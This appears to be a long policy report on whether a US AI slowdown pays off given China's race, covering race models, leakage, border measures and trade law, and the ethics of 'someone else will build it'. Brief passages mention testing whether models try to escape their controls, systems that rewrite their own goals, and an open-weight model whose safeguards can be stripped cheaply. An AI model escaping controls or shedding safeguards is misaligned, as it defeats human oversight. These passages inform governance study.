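A 30-day delay in American training would shorten the American lead by about a month if China continued at full speed. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much the lead matters, how careful China would be if it got ahead, and whether Chinese developers can keep up their pace without new American models to learn from.

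### What a lead could buy

Amodei thinks of the lead mainly as time for safety work. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, he argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. When they use that time therefore matters. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too simple to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation* asks whether the same is true now, since a country that gives up its lead this year cannot use it when models are more dangerous.

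A lead could also bring military power. Amodei warns that China could dominate democracies with AI-driven drones. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he compared very powerful AI to a country of 10 million people who could each win a Nobel Prize in any field. In May 2026 Anthropic argued for a third benefit, that the countries that lead in AI can shape the norms that govern it. According to The Decoder, the company thought the United States could get 12 to 24 months ahead by closing loopholes in its chip controls and stopping Chinese developers from copying its models.

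A lead might help in negotiations, because a country that is ahead can offer to slow down. But a rival that expects to catch up soon has reason to delay a deal, and one that doesn't expect to may see any freeze as a way to keep it behind.

Critics reply that these benefits depend on details the argument usually omits. Bauschard asks whether an advantage works outside a benchmark, whether the other side can counter it, and whether it will outlast the next model release. One country could have the best model while the other has more robots and factories. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* points out that electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and did so mostly through communication, transport and logistics, not new weapons. Its author accepts that AI could spread faster if it speeds up its own development.

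A few months' lead probably matters most in cyberattacks, because an attacker can use a better model the day it is ready. It matters much less for drones, which a country still has to build in large numbers. A very large lead could be dangerous. Bauschard cites a warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, that China might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it believed the United States was about to gain a lasting advantage.

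Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the American lead in computing power, which he puts at about 9 to 1, matters more than the lead in models. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, which would let it do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. The speed advantage is smaller because researchers cannot run every experiment at once. The United States could therefore lose a few months of its lead in models and still have the means to regain them.

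Computing power also determines how many copies of a model a country can run. Suppose China has 1 unit and uses half of it for research. If the United States has 9 units and also uses half a unit for research, it has 8.5 left to run AI in its economy and armed forces, 17 times as much as China has left. Parrack considers the objection that China could pool its computing power while American companies compete with each other. His argument depends on export controls continuing to work.

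### Models of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of how a lead affects safety. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster for everyone.

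A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it places on a rival's success falls as enmity rises, from 0.5 at an enmity of one half to 0 at full enmity, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows how capable each team is, and the leader is 0.3 ahead in capability with full enmity. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win by choosing slightly less than 0.2. It would take that risk, because defeat is worth nothing to it. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its own safety to 0.3, since the second team would then have to give up all safety to win. The chance of disaster is then 70 percent.

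With an enmity of one half, the same leader can choose a safety level of 0.6, because the second team would rather let a fairly careful rival win than take a large risk itself. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a larger lead or lower enmity allows more safety.

Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give the following chances of disaster when the maximum capability is 2, which means skill can matter twice as much as dropping all precautions.

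| | Teams know nobody's capability, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity of one half | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest here because a team that may already be ahead has less reason to take risks. But the model assumes that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) dropped that assumption for a race between two states, so that a better score only raises the chance of winning, by an amount that depends on how decisive the race is. A state that is 0.2 ahead wins 55 percent of the time at a decisiveness of 1 and 98 percent of the time at 20.

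Researchers found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state gains more by cutting corners. States that learn they are far apart in capabilities compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. On balance, knowing each other's capabilities makes states safer unless the race is highly decisive.

A government that exaggerates its lead can frighten a rival into speeding up. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a crash programme. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000.

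The results are mixed for a leader who slows down. The gap between the United States and China is small, and each can see the other's published models. If the race is decisive, a slowdown that shrinks the gap could lead both to take more risks. But the race is not very decisive if the loser can copy the winner within months, and then both can be more cautious. *Safety Not Guaranteed* adds a case in which a shrinking gap helps. When the two sides are very hostile and the one behind is capable, it gambles on risky technology to catch up, and may stop gambling once it has caught up.

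Other models differ on whether fear of a disaster can restrain a race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the prize for winning is so large that players race however bad the shared catastrophe would be. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could instead lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a country which races makes its rival more likely to race too. These models all treat a country as a single player, so they cannot show what happens when a government wants to slow down but its companies do not.

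### When a delay lowers the total risk

An example with invented numbers shows how these considerations combine. Only the country that finishes first can cause a disaster. The home country's AI has a 20 percent risk of causing one if its developers hurry, and a 12 percent risk if they delay to do more safety work. The rival's AI has a 30 percent risk. The delay raises the rival's chance of finishing first from 10 percent to 35 percent.

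Without the delay, the total risk is 90 percent of 20 plus 10 percent of 30, which is 21 percent. With the delay, it is 65 percent of 12 plus 35 percent of 30, or 18.3 percent. The delay lowers the total risk even though it makes the more careless country much more likely to win.

| Risk from the rival's AI | Total risk without delay | Total risk with delay | Rival's chance of finishing first at which delay stops paying |
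|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21% | 18.3% | 50% |
| 50% | 23% | 25.3% | 29% |

If the other numbers stay the same, the delay lowers total risk as long as the rival's risk is below about 41 percent. Supporters and opponents of a slowdown may therefore agree about the danger of American AI and disagree only about how careless China would be.

The delay could also change the rival's conduct. If the home country published its safety research and this lowered the rival's risk from 50 to 40 percent, the total risk with the delay would be 21.8 percent, less than the original 23. If instead the rival depended on copying, so that the delay raised its chance of winning only to 20 percent, the total would be 19.6 percent, even with the rival's risk still at 50.

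The example so far counts only disasters, and treats a safe Chinese victory as no worse than a safe American one. Many American politicians would reject that. In the version where the rival's risk is 30 percent, the delay stops being worthwhile once a government considers a safe victory for the rival more than about 15 percent as bad as a disaster. This is a form of what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. Someone who thinks of a disaster as extinction will probably put the figure well below 15 percent, but someone who thinks of it as a very expensive cyberattack could easily put it higher.

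A delay may also give the rival less time to catch up than its length implies. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and that the company has had to notify more than 100 organisations of improper activity by its agents. A company that works more slowly and avoids such setbacks may finish at about the same time as one that doesn't slow down.

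### How far behind is China?

Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, as Qi reported. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of about 3 percent in October. A percentage of a test score is hard to interpret, even though these numbers make the two countries look almost equal.

Earlier editions of the Index took such figures from Arena, a website where users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. If the 2.7 percent lead also comes from Arena, it equals about 40 points on a scale where the best models score around 1,500, and users would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. Most users ask ordinary questions that both models answer well, so their votes are weak evidence of which model is better at breaking into a computer network or designing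 its successor.

Other analysts estimate how many months Chinese models take to match the capabilities of American ones. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, puts the gap at 3 to 12 months, according to a translation in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). The AI Futures Project's estimate of four to eight months falls inside this range. The center's evidence includes a software engineering test of four models that are now old. The Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 solved 50 to 56 percent of the problems, 5 to 10 percentage points below the American models GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

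The gap may be growing again. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that export controls and a crackdown on copying from American models could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

None of these comparisons includes models that companies use only internally. If American companies hold back their best models while they improve security, as Anthropic has done, China will seem to catch up even if the real gap is unchanged. The estimates in months are still more useful than the percentages for deciding how long a delay the United States can risk, but they are too uncertain to show whether three months would be safe and six reckless.

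### Would China slow down too?

Followers can learn from a leader by reading its published research, hiring people who know its methods, or stealing its secrets. They can also use distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. This is much cheaper than working out independently how to produce answers of that quality.

If Chinese developers depend on all this, American restraint slows them as well, and leakage is negative. Suppose China is six months behind and the United States works at half speed for a year. American developers make only as much progress in that year as they would normally make in six months. Chinese developers who need no help make a full twelve months' progress and draw level. Chinese developers who can only reproduce what the Americans did six months earlier make nine months' progress. In that case,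 the slowdown reduces American progress by six months and Chinese progress by three, so the leakage rate is minus 50 percent.

Even then, the American lead shrinks. China is still six months behind, but because the Americans have been working at half speed, they have made only three months' worth of progress in that time. A follower that depends on the leader can't overtake it, but can still catch up with models that already exist.

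There is substantial evidence that Chinese developers depend on American models, but most of it comes from interested parties. The Decoder reports that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), two committee chairmen concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Both Anthropic and the chairmen want laws against the practice. The number of exchanges shows that Chinese developers valued Claude's answers, but it doesn't measure how much worse their models would have been without them.

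Evidence also suggests that Chinese developers can make progress of their own. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology, told a House committee in April 2026 that a shortage of computing power had pushed them to find better algorithms and engineering methods. Qi reports that American and Chinese models have taken turns at the top of various rankings since early 2025. A developer that only copied would never come first, but one that added its own work to what it copied could come first on a single test.

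*America First*, an essay on Substack, uses a rough estimate by the researcher Gavin Leech to argue that a coordinated American slowdown would probably also slow progress on open models in other countries. Its author calls this speculation. The essay also suggests that American companies could publish new capabilities more slowly without slowing their internal progress as much. That would preserve the lead better than a pause in training, because followers would have less to copy while the leader kept progressing. But it would do little to reduce the danger from models that companies use internally.

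Chinese progress seems most likely to depend partly on American progress. Chinese developers would probably catch up with today's American models at nearly their present speed, then advance more slowly than they would have behind a faster leader. A short American slowdown would therefore lose part of the lead without slowing China much. A longer one would slow China more, but by then China might already have caught up. The *Cruxes* post points to rules that avoid this problem, such as limits on publishing research and sharing model weights, which slow foreign developers more than American ones. The United States could combine such rules with a domestic limit on development.

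### What Chinese experts and officials want

China's existing AI rules deal mostly with content, and it has no comprehensive AI law. In May 2026 the government confirmed that it was speeding up work on one (Kanchwala, 2026, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*). ChinaTalk reported that an informal draft Chinese scholars published in 2024 would have exempted some open-source models from many duties. A similar exemption in the actual law would cover many of China's best models, since their developers publish the weights.

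Several influential experts rejected a slowdown at a forum on AI governance at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology on 2 December 2026, according to Kanchwala's summary of a South China Morning Post report. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount". Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests.

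The Chinese experts were answering Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, who had both written two days earlier that their companies had slowed some of their work. Altman said that OpenAI had done so "at a real competitive cost" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). The experts did not offer to match the slowdown. In this small but direct test, leading by example has not worked so far.

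The experts still did not reject all limits. Gao would restrict systems that could exceed their original design or rewrite their own goals, a danger close to the one Amodei's speed limit is meant to address. Gong compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not prevented innovation, and called for mandatory incident reporting. He also wanted the two countries to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report to each other. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the discussion, warned that developers may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set for it.

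Some Chinese experts have gone further, and in 2023 several supported an open letter calling for a pause on models more powerful than GPT-4, according to the South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others*. Chen and Chen's *Chinese and US experts agree that AI use in defence sector* reported that Chinese and American specialists at another Hong Kong forum agreed that governments should restrict military uses of AI. These people advise the government or speak for themselves, and they can't commit China to anything. But their views suggest that China would be much more willing to discuss incident reports and limits on self-improving systems than a general slowdown that preserved the American lead.

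### What to measure

Researchers could use the slowdowns at Anthropic and OpenAI to measure how much China depends on American models. They could give each new Chinese model a set of unpublished tests, record when one reaches the scores that the best American models had in November 2026, and track how quickly Chinese models improve after that. If Chinese developers catch up at the expected pace and then stall until new American models appear, they depend heavily on the leader. If they keep improving without stalling, American restraint will not hold them back. A delay of a few weeks is probably too short to show this clearly, but a longer one would.

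Researchers would have to separate the effect of copying from the effect of chip controls, which tightened at the same time. They could compare Chinese developers that lost access to American models with those that had never used them much. If both groups slow down equally, the shortage of chips is the more likely cause.

Governments could test how much a lead matters in cyberattacks by having a new American model attack copies of important networks defended by a model six months older, and then giving the defenders the new model too. If the older model can stop most attacks, a six-month lead is less decisive than Amodei fears.

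The hardest number to estimate is how much more dangerous Chinese development would be. Bessent expects the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release. They could also run the same tests on both countries' models and publish how often each model resisted misuse or tried to escape its controls. Governments could then at least judge whether the rival's risk in the example is closer to 30 or 50 percent, and so whether a delay would help.

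## Market-access conditions and border measures

A country that slows its own AI developers can also set terms for foreign ones. A market-access condition allows a product to be sold in a country only if its maker meets that country's requirements, wherever the product was made. A border adjustment imposes a charge or requirement on imports, meant to match the burden on domestic producers. Under either, a developer that moved abroad would gain no advantage with customers at home, and foreign rivals could not undercut the developers that stayed. The EU's AI Act already sets market-access conditions, and the Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions for a similar purpose. The main current example of a border adjustment is the EU's charge on carbon-intensive imports.

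### The EU's carbon border charge

European steelmakers and other heavy industries need a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) makes importers of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity pay a matching price. S&P Global describes its aim as stopping companies from moving production to countries with weaker climate policies. The importer reports how much carbon the foreign factory emitted in making the goods and buys a certificate for each tonne. The certificate price follows the EU's permit auctions and was €75.36 in the first quarter of 2026 (Stone, *CBAM*, 2026).

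Suppose a foreign mill emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide to make a tonne of steel. At that price, the full charge is about €151. If the mill has already paid €20 per tonne of carbon dioxide at home, the importer gets a credit of €40 and owes €111. For now, importers owe much less because European producers still receive many free permits, and importers get a matching reduction until those permits end in 2034.

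The credit covers only what the producer actually paid. Free permits and refunds reduce it, and an independent certifier must confirm the payments (Haas, 2026, *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*). An importer without measured emissions can use default values set by the European Commission.

The EU's carbon border charge has applied to imports since January 2026, but nobody has paid it yet because importers can't buy certificates until February 2027 (KPMG, 2026). They have until 30 September 2027 to hand in certificates for their 2026 imports, and Mondaq puts the penalty at €100 for each tonne they fail to cover. On 1 December the EU's member governments and Parliament provisionally agreed to strengthen the system (Council of the EU, *Carbon border adjustment mechanism*, 2026). The charge still depends on the EU's domestic carbon rules, because the price for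 importers follows the price of EU carbon permits. Permit prices fell by almost €30 in early 2026 after several member governments called for a weaker carbon market.

The EU now gives credit for carbon prices paid in Turkey, China, India, South Korea, Britain and several other countries. The South Korean, Chinese and British carbon markets all started before the EU adopted the charge in 2023, so Turkey is better evidence that the charge has led other governments to act. Turkey is the second-largest exporter of the covered goods to the EU by weight, according to Oral (2026) in *AB karbon faturasını artırdı*. In July 2025 it passed a law providing for a carbon market. The credit gives it a good reason to price carbon, because money its factories pay at home stays in Turkey. But Turkey had been preparing a carbon market for years, so the charge may only have sped it up. Britain plans its own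 border charge for 2027, at a much lower cost to importers than the EU's, as Silva (2026) reports in *UK unveils indicative CBAM calculation values for 2027*.

### What an AI version would need

A border charge must be based on something measurable, and AI risk has no standard unit like the tonne of carbon. Training compute can be measured, but it is an unreliable guide to risk because a small model can be more dangerous than a large one. A developer could also pay the charge without making its model any safer. If audits cost American developers $2 million per model and the government charged foreign developers the same amount, a company that spends $1 billion on training would just pay it. A market-access condition makes more sense because it keeps a model that fails the required tests off the market, however much its developer is willing to pay.

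Regulators would also have to verify what foreign developers do. They can test a finished model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards in their own laboratory, but they need inspectors or monitoring devices in the data center to learn whether the developer protected the model from theft or used a riskier one internally. *A guide to the EU CBAM* (Neder, 2026) lists the availability of verifiers to visit Chinese plants as a challenge even for steel, and Chinese AI developers have more secrets to protect than steel mills. A regulator could borrow CBAM's idea of default values and treat any model it cannot verify as having failed. That would encourage developers to cooperate, but it would also keep out safe models whose makers refuse inspection.

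Finally, the government needs a place to enforce the rule.

| Point of control | What the government could require | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| App stores and websites | Remove services that have not met the condition | The same model may run inside another company's product |
| Cloud companies | Refuse to host unapproved models | Customers can use their own machines |
| Sales to businesses | Business customers use only approved models and list the models in their products | Small firms are hard to check |
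| Public procurement | Agencies and contractors use only approved models | Most of the market is private |

Open-weight models are the hardest to control. The House committees' November 2026 report on Chinese models used Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash as examples. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, and one assistant handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so there was no import to tax or stop. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that users can also adapt and rename a downloaded model until its origin is hard to trace.

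The duty would therefore have to fall on the company that uses the model. Large companies would probably comply, because they have lawyers and care about their reputations, but criminals would not. In autumn 2026 hackers broke into several of South Korea's largest banks, and the committee cites reports that they used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. No South Korean import rule could have stopped someone from running that model in another country.

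Changes in licensing may give regulators more ways to intervene. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, which would create contracts that a government could regulate.

### Certifying countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose judging countries instead of individual models or companies. Their plan has four main parts:

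1. An International AI Organization sets minimum standards and certifies countries whose laws and enforcement meet them.
2. Members ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries.
3. Members can also refuse to export AI chips and other inputs to those countries.
4. A country must write these trade restrictions into its own law to be certified.

The fourth part is meant to stop members from leaving enforcement to others. Punishing a rule-breaker usually takes a new political decision, and each country would rather another country did it. Under this part, the restrictions would apply automatically unless members acted together to prevent them. Trager and colleagues admit that if a large market left, others might follow and the arrangement could collapse.

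In one version of the standards, each country would license companies that train large models, data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, and the training of any model above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's current threshold for systemic risk. National regulators would inspect their own companies, so governments would not have to show frontier secrets to foreign inspectors. Small countries could ask the organisation to inspect for them.

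Aviation provides a precedent. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries supervise their airlines to international standards, and it can bar airlines from operating in the United States if their home country does not. A country with a large market can thus enforce standards alone, but in aviation governments had already agreed on the standards. Trager and colleagues also cite the Financial Action Task Force, which publicly lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022. This shows that the threat of exclusion can change laws, but not that it reduces money laundering.

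The ban on goods would be the hardest part to enforce, because a car designed with the help of an uncertified model looks like any other car. The European Commission has proposed extending the carbon charge to 180 products made from steel and aluminium, but a similar list for AI could eventually include almost everything. Members could more realistically limit the ban to products that run a model while in use.

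### Do existing restrictions aim at safety or rivalry?

Governments already restrict some Chinese models. One way to judge the purpose of such a restriction is to check whether it would also apply to an equally risky domestic model.

In early 2025 Italy blocked the Chinese developer DeepSeek's chatbot over its handling of personal data, and Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek from government use on security grounds. South Korea suspended new downloads of the app in February and allowed them again in April, after the company changed its privacy practices. None of these measures concerned catastrophic risk, but the South Korean case is the closest to a working market-access condition, because DeepSeek could meet the requirement and return.

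American proposals depend more on nationality. The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in June 2025, would bar federal agencies from using AI from companies tied to China and other adversaries without special approval. MeriTalk quotes John Moolenaar, one of the bill's sponsors, as saying that the country was in "a new Cold War". Such a rule could allow a badly tested American model while excluding a well-tested Chinese one. The security argument for it is that an agency may be unable to detect a hidden fault that a hostile government put into a model. But Baksh and Friedman (2025), in *House China panel proposes ban on federal agencies using artificial intelligence tech*, describe the bill as part of an effort to promote American companies over Chinese ones.

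The House report of November 2026 mixes safety concerns with concerns about dependence on Chinese suppliers. Its best safety evidence is about an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. An American developer found that the model could build complete cyberattacks on its own, at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and users could strip out its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. An American open-weight model with the same abilities would be just as dangerous, yet the report favors building open-weight models in the United States.

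The report also recommends keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, testing them systematically, and creating an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The tests and the list would improve safety if they covered every model, but would mainly help American competitors if they covered only Chinese ones.

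### What trade law allows

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid a country from treating imports worse than its own products, or one member's goods worse than another's. The rules allow exceptions for measures that protect health or conserve natural resources, as long as the measures are not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism.

The *US–Shrimp* case tested these exceptions on a rule about how foreigners made a product. The United States banned shrimp from countries that did not require nets with an escape hatch for sea turtles. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO. In 1998 its Appellate Body accepted the purpose of the ban but ruled that the United States had applied it unfairly. American officials had insisted that other countries adopt essentially the US programme, and had given countries around the Caribbean three years to adapt but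 the complainants only four months. The United States then agreed to accept programmes that worked equally well and offered to negotiate with the Asian countries. Malaysia challenged the revised approach and lost in 2001.

An AI rule would have a better chance if, like the revised version, it accepted foreign safety rules that work as well as domestic ones, gave every country the same notice and came after a serious attempt to negotiate.

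A chatbot running in a foreign data center is probably a service, so the General Agreement on Trade in Services would apply. Under that agreement, countries have to open only the service sectors they have agreed to open. It also has exceptions for public order, life and health, but the government must show that its measure is necessary, which is difficult if a milder one would work. In *US–Gambling* (2005), the Appellate Body accepted that the United States could restrict online betting to protect public morals. The defense failed because American law appeared to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races. A safety rule that exempted American AI developers would have the same weakness.

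Trager and colleagues also point to exceptions for essential security interests. These appeal to governments because they seem to let each country judge its own needs, though a WTO panel ruled in 2019 that it could review such claims. Retaliation may matter more than the law. The Appellate Body stopped working in December 2019, after the United States blocked new appointments. Trump threatened the EU after it fined Google.

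### The protectionism objection

Aaronson (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, warns that governments can use AI rules to favour their own companies, sometimes without meaning to. She notes that even the EU's rules requiring disclosure of training data could look discriminatory, because most of the high-risk models they cover are American or Chinese. She argues that such policies reduce trust between countries, entrench a few giant companies, and shut out foreign competitors that might have offered more trustworthy AI.

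A serious objection to market-access conditions is that developers under a strict rule at home would want a condition that only they could meet. Airbnb and other businesses that use cheap Chinese models would then pay more, and customers might be no safer.

Supporters can reply that Aaronson's main example is the American effort to deny China chips, data and capital, and that a Chinese developer cannot regain access to these by behaving better. It could, however, meet a safety condition, provided the government published the tests, applied them to domestic models too and let independent experts run them. Aaronson recognises that trade agreements leave room for rules that protect health, privacy and security. But the American proposals so far are mostly based on a model's country of origin, so her suspicion is reasonable for now.

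### How much leakage would this stop?

Market-access conditions work best against the relocation of American developers, which is the least likely form of leakage. They are much weaker against rivals with large home markets. Neder calculates that the steel covered by the EU charge makes up only 0.8 percent of China's flat steel production. If China's covered exports were as carbon-intensive as its national average, the fees would reach about €1.4 billion a year by 2034. But China could send its cleanest steel to Europe and keep making dirtier steel for everyone else. The fees would then drop to about €300 million, and Chinese exporters would come out €147 million ahead because the charge raises prices in Europe.

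A Chinese AI developer could similarly offer Americans one carefully tested model while training riskier ones for use in China. As with EU rules, keeping two versions would cost little if the condition required only a filter, but much more if it required changes to training.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an American limit cuts domestic training by 100 units and Chinese developers add 30: 10 to serve customers in America, 8 to serve customers in China and 12 to serve customers elsewhere. A perfectly enforced American market-access condition would remove the 10 units that serve American customers, reducing the leakage rate from 30 to 20 percent. If allies that make up half of the market elsewhere adopted the same condition, the rate would fall to 14 percent.

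Climate models give a slightly more hopeful result. In the studies that Branger and Quirion pooled, border measures reduced average carbon leakage from 14 to 6 percent. AI conditions would probably do less, because companies can download open-weight models for free and the Chinese government has military reasons to support its developers whatever they sell abroad. But China's leading AI firms would need revenue from foreign customers to pay for much larger training runs. Closing rich markets to untested models would limit these firms' growth, though they could still sell to the many developing countries that already use their models.

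## Does "someone else will build it" excuse taking part?

People who expect rivals to fill any gap can use leakage as a personal excuse as well as an objection to policy. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, told The New York Times in 2023 that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have". Companies and governments make the same argument, which has two premises and a conclusion:

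1. If I hold back, someone else will do the same thing, at least as badly.
2. An act is not wrong if it leaves the world no worse than it would otherwise have been.
3. So it is not wrong for me to take part, and it may be good if I am more careful than whoever would replace me.

The first premise is factual and the second is moral. The excuse fails if either is false.

### How complete is the replacement?

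The best figures on how much others replace come from fossil fuels. The Hague Court of Appeal's *Shell plc c Milieudefensie* (2024) reports an estimate that climate researchers cited in a lawsuit against the oil company Shell. If the United States stopped issuing new extraction licences, world consumption would fall by only 20 to 60 percent of the cut in American production, so other producers would replace 40 to 80 percent of it.

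If a developer gives up AI work carrying 100 units of risk and others take up 60 percent of it (a leakage rate of 60 percent), the refusal still prevents 40 units of risk, provided the others are equally careful. It increases total risk only if their work is more than about 1.7 times as dangerous as the developer's would have been.

Even if a rival fully replaces a developer that refuses to take part, the replacement takes time. Suppose defenders need 24 months to protect computer networks against a new kind of AI attack. One developer could release a model capable of the attack now but refuses, and a rival releases an equivalent six months later. If the defenders can start work now without the model, the networks are exposed for 18 months instead of 24.

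Sometimes replacement is fast and makes things worse. Between 2020 and 2023 China informally restricted imports of Australian coal, which had made up about 26 percent of its imported power-station coal and almost half of its imported steelmaking coal. The UQ Gas & Energy Transition Research Centre's *What lessons can Australia learn from China's coal import bans?* (2026) found that Indonesia, Russia, Mongolia and China's own mines filled the gap. China did not burn less coal, and its emissions probably rose because some of the new coal was lower quality. But this was a buyer turning away one seller, who could still look for other customers, whereas a seller who leaves coal in the ground takes it off the world market.

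The record in AI is mixed. Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022 but did not release it, partly to avoid speeding up the field. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so Anthropic's restraint delayed public chatbots by months at most. But ChatGPT led Google to rush out its own chatbot. A company that takes part can cause its competitors to move faster, and the "someone else will build it" excuse does not account for that harm.

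People can also be wrong about what their rivals are doing. Many physicists joined the American atomic bomb project because they feared that Germany would build the bomb first, but Germany had given up any serious attempt by 1942. When Joseph Rotblat learned in late 1944 that there was no German bomb to beat, he left the project, but nearly all of his colleagues stayed.

### The chemist who could refuse

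The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the "someone else will do it" excuse in a 1975 essay, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He gives the example of a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist thinks it would be better if nobody did this research but says, correctly, that someone else would take the job. Glover points out that the same excuse would cover a hired killer, since somebody will always take that work too.

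Even so, Glover thinks that only consequences matter. As Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) summarises his view, an action that would genuinely make no difference isn't wrong. But he thinks people who use the excuse overlook several consequences:

- The scientist could do useful research instead, which the replacement might never have done.
- A refusal on principle slightly lowers the standing of weapons research among colleagues. The other candidates would have no such effect, because they would merely complain about the job market.
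- Someone who takes the job and secretly works slowly has to keep lying, and may become less honest in the rest of life.
- One refusal can encourage others, and theirs can encourage more. Glover calls such effects spirals, and they can also run downwards.

These effects are not always decisive. Glover imagines a scientist with little influence, a large family and hardly any chance of other work, for whom taking the job might do less harm overall than refusing it.

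Bernard Williams had described a similar man in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George is a chemist in poor health with small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that works on chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man with no scruples, who will probably pursue the research with more zeal. If outcomes are all that matter, George should accept, since his family gains and the research moves more slowly.

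Williams doubted that this could be the right answer. George has built his life partly around commitments such as his opposition to these weapons. A theory that requires him to drop them whenever someone worse would take his place makes his actions depend on other people's plans. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity.

Glover answers that when people refuse to take part in wrongdoing, others often suffer for it. He discusses another of Williams's cases, in which soldiers will shoot twenty prisoners unless a visitor shoots one, in which case they will release the other nineteen. Glover thinks a visitor who refuses in order to protect his own integrity gives himself too much weight. We can admire someone who could not bring himself to shoot and still think he chose wrongly.

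The two cases differ in how certain the outcome is. The visitor knows that nineteen people will live, but George can only guess how much faster the other chemist would work. An AI researcher who joins a company to make it safer usually has to guess at the outcome too.

### Harms that people do together

Glover also considers harms too small for anyone to notice. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch, a plate of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit takes one bean from every plate. Nobody notices the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed no one. But the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm.

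In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. Suppose two gunmen shoot someone at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have been fatal. Each gunman can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. But the victim would have lived if neither had fired, so together they harmed the victim.

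This principle fits AI companies that are already racing. If three companies each say that the other two would build the dangerous system anyway, they are in the gunmen's position. The principle fits George less well, because his rival acts only if George refuses, so there is no second act to combine with George's.

Parfit accepted that the case for doing a good deed can depend on whether someone else would do it. In one example, you and three others can save a hundred trapped miners, but a fifth person is ready to take your place. If you could save ten other people on your own, you should do that, because the miners will live either way. A careful engineer at an AI company should therefore ask who would otherwise fill the post. If the next candidate is equally careful, the engineer adds little there and might do more good elsewhere.

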